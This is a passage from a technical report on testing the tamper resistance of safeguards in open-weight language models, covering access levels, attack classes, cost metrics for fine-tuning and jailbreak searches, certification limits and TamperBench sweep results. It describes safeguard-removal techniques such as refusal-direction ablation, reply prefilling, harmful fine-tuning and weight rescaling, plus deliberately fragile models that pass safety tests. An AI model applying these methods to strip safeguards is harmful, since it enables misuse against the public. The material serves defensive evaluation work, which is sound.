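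Accidents and deliberate attacks also call for different statistics. Thousands of businesses may fine-tune the same model without trying to break it, so tests for accidents should measure how often ordinary fine-tuning weakens the safeguard and by how much. Tests for deliberate attacks should still report the most damaging result. A standard should require developers to say whether a claim covers accidents or attacks, and should never accept a test for accidents as evidence of security against attacks.

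### What the tester can reach

Testers can have one of three levels of access to a model. With prompt access, they can only send requests and read the replies. With a fine-tuning service, they can also submit training data, which the developer uses to train a private version on its own computers. With full access, they have the weights and can change them, and they can read or alter the activations while the model runs.

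Tse and colleagues explain that testing a model only through prompts gives a lower bound on what it might do, because the testers may not have found the request that works. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare tampering tests to designing a building to bear several times its intended load. On that view, tampering is a useful stress test even for models whose weights will stay private, whereas for open-weight models it is part of ordinary use.

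A fine-tuning service lies in between, and its results transfer poorly to open weights. The operator can inspect the data, add corrective examples during training, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues exclude defences that work during or after fine-tuning from their tests because nobody can impose them on a downloaded copy. The attacks also differ, because people who misuse a service have to hide harmful examples among harmless ones to get past its filters. When Hossain and colleagues adapted several of these covert methods to open weights, they used only harmful data because there was no filter to evade.

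A service can still be useful before the developer releases a model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe it as a possible step in a gradual release, in which the developer first watches how people adapt the model. They point out that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data at this stage, because the purpose is to see what people would do without restrictions.

A standard for open-weight models therefore has to require full access for outside testers as well as the developer's own staff. An outside organisation with only a chat window can report on the model as released, but it cannot test tamper resistance. Even an attacker who only writes prompts can do more on a private machine than in a chat window, because the person running the model writes the standing instructions that normally come from the operator and can also write the opening of the model's reply.

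### The classes of change

Full access permits a long list of modifications. A standard has to include each of the following or expressly exclude it:

- **Fine-tuning** may be full or parameter-efficient.
- **Activation changes** steer the model while it runs, for example by suppressing a pattern linked to refusing.
- **Pruning** removes weights or whole components, usually to make the model smaller or faster.
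- **Quantization** stores each weight with fewer digits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- **Distillation** trains a second model to imitate the first one's output.
- **Added search tools** let the model look up documents, which can supply knowledge that its weights lack.

Casper et al. and Tse et al. both add backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, to the list of changes an attacker may make. A full list would also include direct editing of weights.

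Casper and colleagues report that pruning, merging, quantization and the other changes can also weaken safety. They found that nobody had yet studied these changes as deliberate attacks on models with tamper-resistant training, so the evidence on current defences mostly concerns fine-tuning. A developer who reports only fine-tuning results may have tested only the kind of change that the defence was built to resist.

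Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers with the resources to distil the model or train a new one from scratch. Distillation transfers the model's abilities to a different set of weights, where a defence built into the original weights may have no effect. An attacker who can train a comparable model hardly needs the original. A standard could therefore accept both exclusions for most tiers, as long as the developer states them next to the result. They would be hard to defend for the top tier, where attackers have resources like the developer's.

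Quantization is much harder to leave out because so many people use it for ordinary reasons. Of the 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs survey, about two-thirds were compressed copies. Many people will only run a model in that form, so testers should check the safeguard in the common compressed formats even if they assume there is no attacker. Merging was less common, at 547 repositories, but some people use it to restore abilities such as reasoning to a stripped model, which matters for any defence that relies on making a stripped model useless.

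People also combine these changes. For example, someone might fine-tune a model, merge it with another and then compress the result. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified at least twice. Testing every sequence would be impossible, but a standard could require tests of a few common ones. It could also require the developer to state, for each class of change, whether testers tried it, excluded it for a stated reason, or did not examine it, so that readers would know a blank meant missing evidence.

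### Tampering without training

One recent experiment shows how much a narrow list can miss. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested three small open-weight models against attacks that involve no training. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, which used safety pretraining to build safety into its main training instead of adding it at the end; and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, a defence designed to make the model's general ability collapse under harmful fine-tuning.

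The researchers used two kinds of tampering. In one, they gave the model a malicious system prompt and wrote the beginning of its reply, so that it continued an answer already under way. This exploits models' tendency to refuse in the first few words of a response. In the other, they removed the signal associated with refusing from the model's internal representations. Both methods require far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

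The rate of harmful responses rose substantially on safety benchmarks, and safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning remained brittle. The self-destructive model is the clearest example of why. It collapses only when someone trains it on harmful data, so an attacker who doesn't train it keeps a working model. More generally, a defence can make training slow, unstable or ruinous without changing what the model already knows or how its refusals work. Such a defence would score highly on fine-tuning tests, and the score would be accurate, but only as a measure of resistance to fine-tuning.

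*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about recent defences and added that attackers are likely to try these efficient methods before fine-tuning. It also proposed removing the refusal signal during safety training, so that the model learns to stay safe without it. According to the paper, this reduced the success of both that attack and fine-tuning. But this is another defence trained against a known attack, and TAR's history is a reason to wait for outside tests.

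Some safeguards withstand attack better than others. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared ten models before and after the removal of the refusal signal, seven of them from different stages or versions of safety pretraining. Models that relied on refusals alone were the most fragile, while those whose developers had also filtered the training data, rewritten unsafe passages and labelled the material kept part of their resistance. Changing activations is not always the more damaging attack. Hossain and colleagues disturbed models' internal representations by a different method, which raised harmfulness comparatively little in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

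The workshop experiment was limited to models with between one and nine billion parameters, and a higher rate of harmful responses doesn't establish that those responses would help anyone carry out an attack. Even so, testing only against fine-tuning is not enough. If someone can get past a small model's specialised defence by writing the first words of its answer, the developer of a larger model needs to check for the same weakness. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls for tests at the level of prompts, internal representations and weights before any release. Testers could sensibly run them in that order, since the first two need no training and a failure in either would show that the defence is inadequate before anyone paid for a long series of fine-tuning runs.

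## Measuring attacker effort

Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, developers of tamper-resistant models try to make removal expensive. Peter Henderson and colleagues stated this aim in the subtitle of their 2023 paper *Self-Destructing Models*, "Increasing the costs of harmful dual uses of foundation models". A test of such a safeguard should therefore estimate roughly how much removing it would cost. Most papers report the number of training steps instead, but two attacks with the same number of steps can differ in cost by a factor of a thousand.

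### Eight ways to count

| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Training steps | How much text each step covers, and the size of the model |
| Examples | How long each example is, and how often the attacker reuses it |
| Tokens | The size of the model |
| Computation | How efficiently the hardware runs, and what it costs |
| Money | The date, and whether the attacker already owns the hardware |
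| Elapsed time | How many machines share the work |
| Skill | How much of the work a published tool already does |
| Access to data | Whether a substitute is easy to find |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The number of tokens in an attack is the number of steps, times the number of examples in each step (the batch size), times the number of tokens in each example (the sequence length). A paper that reports only the number of steps leaves out the batch size and sequence length.

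In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked models with 6.9 billion parameters for up to 10,000 steps, using 16 examples per step and up to 2,048 tokens per example. These settings allow at most 328 million tokens, and they report 305 million, including a second pass through the same text. They say that attacks from different papers are hard to compare. They compare their own attacks with earlier work by the number of unique examples, the number of steps, and steps multiplied by batch size, none of which reflects the length of the examples or the size of the model.

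### From steps to dollars

A standard rule of thumb converts tokens into arithmetic:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction. It does about two more to trace the error back through the model, and another two to work out how each weight should change. For the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives

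6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

To estimate the cost in dollars, we assume that a graphics processor (GPU) of the type O'Brien and colleagues used can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40% of this in practice, and rents for $3 an hour. One attack then takes about 8.8 GPU-hours and costs about $26.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. They ran four attacks on each model, but it is unclear whether the 17 hours covers one attack or all four. If it covers all four, each attack took an average of 8.5 GPU-hours, very close to the estimate. If it covers only one, the GPUs were running at about 10% of their maximum speed and the attack cost about $102. Either way, the attack needed far less computation than the original training, which used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack.

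Casper and colleagues remark that thousands of steps of fine-tuning "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The estimate of $26 to $102 for roughly 10,000 steps is in line with their figure for money, but this attack took hours. An attack that takes minutes would need smaller steps or more machines. The following invented attacks all run for 1,000 steps, with the same assumptions about speed and price:

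| Model size | Examples per step | Tokens per example | Total tokens | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion | 4 | 512 | 2 million | 3.6 minutes | $0.18 |
| 7 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 33 million | 57 minutes | $2.87 |
| 70 billion | 64 | 4,096 | 262 million | 76 hours | $229 |

The last attack takes nearly 1,300 times as much effort as the first, yet a developer could truthfully report for any of these attacks that the safeguard withstood a thousand steps.

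The number of weights an attacker trains is also a poor measure of how much computation an attack requires. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning skips most of the calculations for updating the frozen weights, but those make up only about a third of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning. It reduces memory use by a much larger fraction, which lets the attacker use fewer or cheaper GPUs.

A standard should require testers to publish the quantities that determine an attack's cost: training steps, batch size, sequence length, model size, the share of weights trained, and GPU-hours on a named chip. Anyone can then recalculate the cost when GPU rental prices change, which a dollar figure alone doesn't allow.

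### What the computing bill leaves out

Elapsed time matters less for a model than for a safe, because no alarm will interrupt someone fine-tuning a downloaded model. If the work divides well, attackers can also shorten it by renting more GPUs, since 16 can do in about two hours what two can do in 17, for roughly the same rent. Delay still matters if defenders use it to prepare, but testers can't learn from the attack itself whether they will.

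Data could be a more serious obstacle, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how serious. To teach a model a subject it never learned, an attacker has to find text that covers it. O'Brien and colleagues used a specialist collection that its owners share only with registered users, although an attacker might assemble something similar from published papers. Knowledge that a defence has only hidden is much easier to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, by fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles. They say this kind of attack takes exceptionally few resources because it needs no specialist data.

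Skill is the hardest item to price. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours, at $100 an hour, working out how to defeat a new defence, then runs an attack that costs $100 in computing. The first stripped copy costs $4,100. If the engineer publishes the method, the next person can repeat the attack for $100, and if the engineer publishes the model, everyone else pays only for the download. Testers should therefore report the cost of working out an attack separately from the cost of running it. The first attacker's total cost is the relevant figure for the redistribution of stripped copies described earlier, while the running cost is the relevant figure for people who repeat a published attack.

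### Effort as a curve

Even with a well-chosen unit of effort, testers can't tell when a safeguard failed if they measure the model only before and after the attack. A safeguard that fails immediately can produce the same final result as one that lasts almost to the end. Testers can distinguish the two by measuring the model repeatedly during the attack.

Testers can define the hitting time introduced earlier, τ, by a test score as well as by the model's error. Rosati and colleagues counted the steps models took to exceed 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions at five learning rates. A model protected by TAR was still far short of 60% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but took an average of 66 steps at the highest. Without a defence, the same model took 93 steps at the lowest rate and 10 at the highest. A hitting time therefore means little without the attack settings, and comparing it with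 an undefended model's hitting time matters as much as the number itself.

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, measure what they call onset speed:

onset = the first step t at which compliance(t) ≥ 0.8

Researchers fine-tuned small models for 150 steps. Every five steps, they measured compliance, the share of 60 harmful requests that the model answered. They think enough harmful training eventually breaks any small open-weight model, so the useful question is how soon it breaks.

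Jiang and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety tests can answer that question by building three deliberately fragile models from versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with two or three billion parameters. Each fragile model refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the original, and a detector reading its internal activations could not tell the two apart. Under harmful fine-tuning, the fragile models reached 80% compliance by the first check, at step 5, while the originals took 10 to 25 steps. At four examples per step, that is at most 20 examples for the fragile models and 40 to 100 for the originals. The researchers claim only that such models can exist and pass the usual tests, not that normal training produces them.

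They also propose the Latent Vulnerability Score as a measure of effort for attacks that involve no training. It divides the loss of safety by the size of the change an attacker makes to the model's internal activations. At the layer they had targeted, the fragile models scored between 2.5 and 3.1 times as high as the originals. A standard that covers activation changes will need a unit of this kind, because these attacks have no fine-tuning steps to count.

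A single threshold still discards most of the curve. *TamperTest*, a software framework for testing tamper resistance, follows a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and summarises it in a tamper resistance integral. A simple version, which may differ from the framework's own formula, is

R = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ [1 − h(t)] dt

Here h(t) is the model's harmfulness after t steps, from 0 to 1, and T is the length of the attack. R is the model's average safety over the attack. It is 1 if the model never becomes harmful and 0 if the model is fully harmful from the start.

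Consider two invented safeguards, tested every 250 steps:

| Steps | Harmfulness with safeguard A | Harmfulness with safeguard B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A kept the model fairly safe for at least 750 steps, while B had mostly failed by the first check. At the end of the attack, though, harmfulness was lower with B (0.75) than with A (0.90). If straight lines join the measurements, R is 0.79 for A and 0.35 for B.

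Onset speed depends on the threshold. At 0.7, B fails at step 250 and A at step 1,000. At 0.8, A still fails at step 1,000 but B never does, so B seems unbreakable. The integral also depends on when testers stop. If they continued to 10,000 steps and neither model changed further, R would fall to 0.17 for A and 0.26 for B, and B would rank above A.

So none of these numbers can replace the curve. A standard should require testers to publish all the measurements and to set the threshold and the length of the attack in advance, since a developer who chose them afterwards could pick the values that make the model look safest. The horizontal axis should show computation or money as well as training steps. The curve should also plot the highest harmfulness reached so far, because an attacker can save copies during training and keep the most harmful one, even if further training damages the model.

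### A price for finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has a detailed method for estimating the cost of a different kind of attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable prompt technique that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field. The researchers tested models that companies run on their own servers, and changed no weights.

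Their imagined attacker has a pool of candidate jailbreaks and tries them in random order. The attacker tests each one on 8 requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The search stops at the first candidate to pass. The expected cost is

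cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

where:

- c is the average price of one attempt;
- s is the share of candidates that survive the first test;
- V is the number of candidates in the pool;
- W is the number of candidates expected to pass both tests;
- D is a correction for near-duplicates, equal to 1 if the successful candidates are all different and higher if they are variations on one idea.

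Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and a tenth of candidates survive the first test. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, which cost 35 cents. If 10 candidates in a pool of 1,000 would pass both tests, the attacker expects to test 100 candidates to find one, for $35. A duplicate correction of 1.5 raises the total to $52.50.

The leaderboard's estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard gives a lower limit of $14,200 in each field. That limit applies to an attacker searching the same kind of pool, and someone with better ideas could pay less.

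Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an attacker who already has their software, and they recommend using the figures to compare models rather than as absolute prices. The ranking stayed the same when they varied their assumptions, but the dollar amounts changed a lot. For example, an attacker who skipped the short first test would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemical-weapons jailbreak of Grok 4.5.

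Their results also show roughly how much skill helps an attacker. Of 1,000 randomly assembled candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 assembled by one experienced tester. The expert's candidates succeeded about 12 times as often for Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testers of open-weight safeguards could compare an automatic search with a specialist in the same way.

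Much of the method would carry over to weight changes. Testers would measure spending per fine-tuning run instead of per prompt, and could save money by abandoning unpromising runs early. The number of runs an attacker needs depends on how testers search, which the next section covers. The prompt metric omits the costs of specialist data and engineering time, which would have to be added because either can exceed the computing bill for a weight attack. The method would also have to account for how long an attack keeps working. A company can block a jailbreak after discovering it, but a model stripped of its safeguards keeps working indefinitely. If an attacker spends $5,000 stripping a model and 10,000 people download it, the cost per user is 50 cents.

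### What a proof of resistance would need

All these measurements come from attacks that someone has tried. A proof could in principle cover untried attacks, and two 2026 papers led by Domenic Rosati examine how far that is possible.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* defines what such a proof would have to deliver. The developer measures some property of the released model, and a certificate turns that measurement into a minimum number of steps:

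B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in a stated family

Here θ is the model's weights, γ is the measured property, B is the guaranteed minimum and τ is the hitting time. The guarantee must hold for the fastest attack in the family. If the family includes preparing the model before training it, the certificate must also include the effort that preparation takes, because τ counts only training steps.

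### Proofs about slow training

SpecDef, the defence described earlier, slows fine-tuning by increasing curvature. To support this approach, Rosati and colleagues show that a developer can increase curvature by changing the weights, and then use standard results to link curvature with training time.

For the curvature, they prove a bound of the form

greatest curvature ≥ a × b × c × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

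The quantity b is the most that one chosen weight matrix can stretch its input, and a and c measure the same thing for the parts of the calculation on either side. The cosines measure how well the directions of stretching line up. If the directions line up at least partly, the developer can raise the minimum curvature as far as desired by increasing b. Otherwise, a cosine can be close to zero and the bound is then too low to guarantee much curvature, so the developer may have to alter more layers.

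The link between curvature and training time is less certain. In the formula given earlier for an idealised problem, the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so 10,000 times the curvature means 100 times as many steps. In the paper's second formula, for less well-behaved problems, the number grows with the square of the curvature, so the same increase means 100 million times as many steps. Both formulas describe how many steps a training method may need to guarantee success. A particular attack can succeed sooner, so neither formula alone gives the lower limit on training time that a certificate requires.

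Strong SpecDef settings made training break down at every learning rate the team tried, including with three training methods designed to handle curvature. The team counted a ruined model as a success for the defence, following Henderson and colleagues. Weaker settings sometimes sped up the attack, so applying too little SpecDef could be worse than applying none.

The proof that an attacker can undo defences of this kind assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices add little amplification. Under those conditions, a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker can respond by adding layers that share the stretching. If the largest stretch in a model with n layers is M, adding at most (k − 1) × n layers reduces it to the kth root of M. A stretch of one million falls to 1,000 with k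 = 2 and to 100 with k = 3.

This favours the attacker, who needs only a few more layers to undo a stretch a thousand times larger. In a test of SpecDef on one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one added layer undid a multiplier of 100,000, and three undid a multiplier of one billion.

Protecting every layer increases the memory and time an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues tried this on a model with 360 million parameters, whose refusals normally disappear within 10 steps of fine-tuning. Undoing the strongest protection made the defended model about 10 times larger. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Many home computers still have enough memory for the enlarged model. They conclude that even a substantial increase in the training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or money.

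### Proofs about missing information

Another possible basis for a certificate is the absence of dangerous information, but *Removing Information Content* proves that this absence at release guarantees almost nothing about the speed of an attack. The paper treats information as absent when mutual information is zero. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. An attacker may therefore not need long to teach a model a subject it contained nothing about.

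A guarantee that relies only on mutual information cannot establish that an attacker needs more than one training step. In a toy example, the input is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is the same as the input, and the model multiplies the input by a single weight, a. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs 0, and the mutual information between its output and the answer is zero. Its error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves the weight to 1 and makes the model always right.

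Now suppose the model multiplies the input by two weights, a and b. One release sets a = 0 and b = 1, and another sets both weights to 0. Both releases always output 0 and contain the same information about the answer. An attacker using ordinary training can again make the first release perfect in one step, but can never change the second because the slope is zero for both weights.

The order of training examples can also affect how many steps an attacker needs. Suppose a one-weight model trains on one harmful example, labelled +1 or −1, and nine harmless ones labelled 0. With a step size of 0.5, the weight ends at ±0.5 if the harmful example came last and about ±0.001 if it came first. The weight has the same sign as the harmful label in both cases, so it carries the same information about that label. If an attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1, reducing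 the error to 0.01 takes 12 steps if that example came last in the original training and 19 if it came first.

Real models have a related weakness, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same output. If a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output. But a small training step changes that output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Someone who receives the version that trains more slowly can switch to the faster one before training. A certificate that gives both versions the same score therefore cannot guarantee more training steps than the faster one takes.

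The researchers tried this on a small language model after an unlearning method had reduced its accuracy on a target task almost to chance. Recovering that accuracy took 280 steps, but only 25 after they rescaled some of the model's weights in a way that left every answer unchanged. They ran each version only once.

They also tested two models from *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned each for 293 steps and measured accuracy both on the questions used in training and on questions they had held back:

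| Model | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-back questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to train faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slower | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions, and slowing the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one. The paper's introduction concludes that the resistance reported by O'Brien and colleagues came only from how the weights were scaled. The results support a narrower claim, and a later passage limits the conclusion to these runs and this budget. Each version had only three runs, and the attack was far shorter than the original 10,000 steps. On the held-back questions, the rescaled filtered model still finished six points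 behind the unfiltered one, though the difference could be noise. The main comparison is also between a sped-up filtered model and an unfiltered one that the researchers either left alone or slowed down. By the paper's own reasoning, it should compare the fastest version of each.

The theorem is better supported than that experiment. Filtering or unlearning can still slow an attack in practice, but the theorem means that a developer who shows that information is missing has not yet shown how long an attack will take. A certificate would also have to prove a limit on how much progress training can make at every point in the attack, and neither paper provides one.

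Testers can use the result without waiting for a certificate. Rescaling the weights takes a single pass through part of the model and requires no extra training or data. A standard could require testers to attack several rescaled versions of a model as well as the released one, and to report the version that failed soonest.

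## Finding the strongest attack within a budget

When a safeguard survives an attack, either the safeguard is strong or the tester set up the attack badly. A tester who fine-tunes a model must choose the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of steps and the format of the examples. If the learning rate is too low, the model barely changes before the budget runs out, and if it is too high, training wrecks the model and it produces nonsense. The tester records a failed attack in both cases, though a setting in between might have removed the safeguard in minutes. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, the learning rate alone made a large difference to how long TAR lasted.

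A hyperparameter sweep repeats an attack under many settings and keeps the most damaging result. Testers have to choose which settings to try, because there are too many to try them all. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. For example, six training lengths, two schedules for the step size, three ways to format the examples and four sizes for the added weights in parameter-efficient fine-tuning make 144 combinations. Trying each combination at ten learning rates would take 1,440 runs for one attack on one model.

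### How TamperBench searches

TamperBench, the toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, uses those same options in its sweeps. The team tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with built-in defences, which the team used as the defences' designers had published them.

They used nine attacks:

- two that fine-tune on harmless text, one full and one parameter-efficient, to represent accidents;
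- two that fine-tune on harmful answers, again one full and one parameter-efficient;
- one that fine-tunes on harmful answers in a second language;
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which teach the model to comply when a request contains a particular jailbreak;
- one that leaves the weights alone and disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

The team ran 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. In each trial, a search program picks settings based on the scores so far, runs the attack and scores the altered model. The team measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1, and general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The exception was the attack on internal representations, which the team ran at only one fixed setting because each run took seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. The other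 eight attacks add up to 6,720 trials.

From each set of 40, they kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than a tenth of its general ability. The worst case for a model is then a constrained maximum:

W(M) = max H(M′), over all tested copies M′ with U(M′) ≥ 0.9 × U(M)

Here M is the model before the attack, M′ is an altered copy, H is harmfulness and U is general ability. The result counts only if a model that answers 45% of the ability questions correctly before the attack still answers at least 40.5% correctly after it.

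The constraint is there because an attack can make a model comply with every request but leave it with very little knowledge. Without the constraint, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model would be little help to anyone planning harm. The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary, though, and it affects the results. Allowing a loss of 20% raised the harmfulness scores further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A standard could call for results at two or three limits.

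The search program looks for the highest harmfulness without accounting for the constraint. The testers only afterwards discard the models that lost too much ability, so the program may use many of its 40 trials on settings that ruin the model. A search that took both scores into account would waste fewer trials. W is only the worst result the testers found, and an attacker with more trials or better ideas could exceed it.

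### What the search found

The worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Among the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Hossain and colleagues also averaged each model's results across the malicious attacks, and for these models that average was between 0.82 and 0.85. The two figures are so close because nearly every kind of harmful fine-tuning worked:

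| Attack | Harmfulness, averaged over the models |
|---|---:|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.82 |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in a second language | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | 0.76 |

The attack at the top of the table trains the model on requests where being helpful conflicts with being cautious. It was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who ran only this attack would have understated the worst case for the other seven. The mild effect reported earlier for the attack on internal representations may reflect poor settings, since that attack was run with one setting and the others had 40 trials.

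Safety training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. Developers usually release a base model, which only continues text, and a post-trained version that follows instructions. After malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base model 0.84. In the Llama family, the instruction-trained versions scored higher than the base models, mainly because they gave better harmful answers once they complied. The smallest models refused about as often as large ones but scored lower because their answers were worse. A developer can't assume that a result for one version of a model applies to another.

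The team also ran a few attacks on larger models, with 30 trials per attack. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. It brought Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama model. The competing-objectives attack brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, almost the same as the smaller Qwen3 model. These few results show no sign that size protects a model.

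They also concern refusals only. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that lack dangerous knowledge because their developers had filtered the training data.

### Defences under the same search

Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven published defences, applied each to three models (Llama 3 8B, its Instruct version and Qwen3-8B), and attacked the 21 resulting models in the same way. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine severely damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, but these models' average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

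This comparison was somewhat unfair to the defences. The attacker had 40 attempts to find good settings, while the defences mostly used settings from their original papers, some of them chosen for other models. The rebuilt defences may also have been poor copies. The team checked for this, and found no benefit from RSN-Tune with either their own version or the original code.

They therefore ran a second experiment, in which the defender could search too, against the weakened attack described earlier (at most 64 steps, with 2% of the data harmful):

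1. They ran 40 trials of the weakened attack on the undefended model and kept the most damaging settings.
2. They searched for the defence settings that did best against that one attack.
3. They attacked the tuned defence with a fresh search, at both the weakened and the full strength.

Tuning the defences helped against the weakened attack. Besides Booster's large improvement on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.41 with Booster on the Llama 3 8B base model, and from 0.39 to 0.22 with a variant of TAR on the Instruct version. The model also lost less general ability with the tuned defences in five of six cases. None of these improvements held against the full-strength attack.

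The third step is worth copying because, without it, the team would have measured only how well the defence worked against one attack that its designer had already seen. A standard should require a new search whenever a developer changes the defence.

Rankings of defences can also change when testers revise their methods. An earlier abstract by Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as the leading defence. Triplet appears to be CRL under another name, and in the final version CRL's average under malicious attacks is the same as the undefended model's.

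### When the defence has already damaged the model

The published TAR model had the best worst-case score of the five ready-made defences, 0.12 below the undefended model's. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from not following instructions, since 22% of its replies didn't give an answer letter as the prompt asked. When Hossain and colleagues had another language model grade the replies by content, the score rose to 24%.

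The selection rule doesn't account for this damage, because it compares each attacked model with the same model just before the attack. An attacked copy of TAR needs to score only 16.2% to count as useful, so it passes the ability test, although the undefended model would have failed at a much higher score. The harmfulness score is then lower partly because a model this weak gives poor answers to all requests, including harmful ones.

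Comparing every attacked copy with the original, undefended model would not solve the problem. An attacked copy of TAR would then have to reach 40.5%, more than twice its score on release. Probably no run would qualify, and the safeguard would look unbreakable because it had damaged the model so much. It is simpler to keep the rule and also require a figure for how much ability the model lost when the developer added the defence.

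Che and colleagues combine the two in a single score for unlearning methods:

score = (loss of dangerous knowledge − loss of general ability) / largest possible loss of dangerous knowledge

An ideal method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. In their tests, the best TAR model lost 42 points of dangerous knowledge and 38 points of general ability. Random guessing would have meant a loss of 45 points of dangerous knowledge, so the model's score was (42 − 38) / 45, or 0.09. Circuit breaking scored 0.96. A combined score is useful for ranking methods, but it can't distinguish a method that does nothing from one that removes dangerous knowledge and general ability together, so testers should publish both losses.

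### Do known attacks predict unknown ones?

No sweep can include an attack that nobody has invented yet. The best evidence on whether results from known attacks give some indication of how a model will fare against new ones comes from the same study by Che and colleagues. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. Adding a TAR model published by TAR's designers brought the total to 65. They also tested nine ready-made variants of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

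They attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt and six tampered with the model: two disturbed its activations, one pruned it, and three fine-tuned it. The scores below are percentages of biosecurity questions answered correctly, for the best version from some of the methods:

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
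|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

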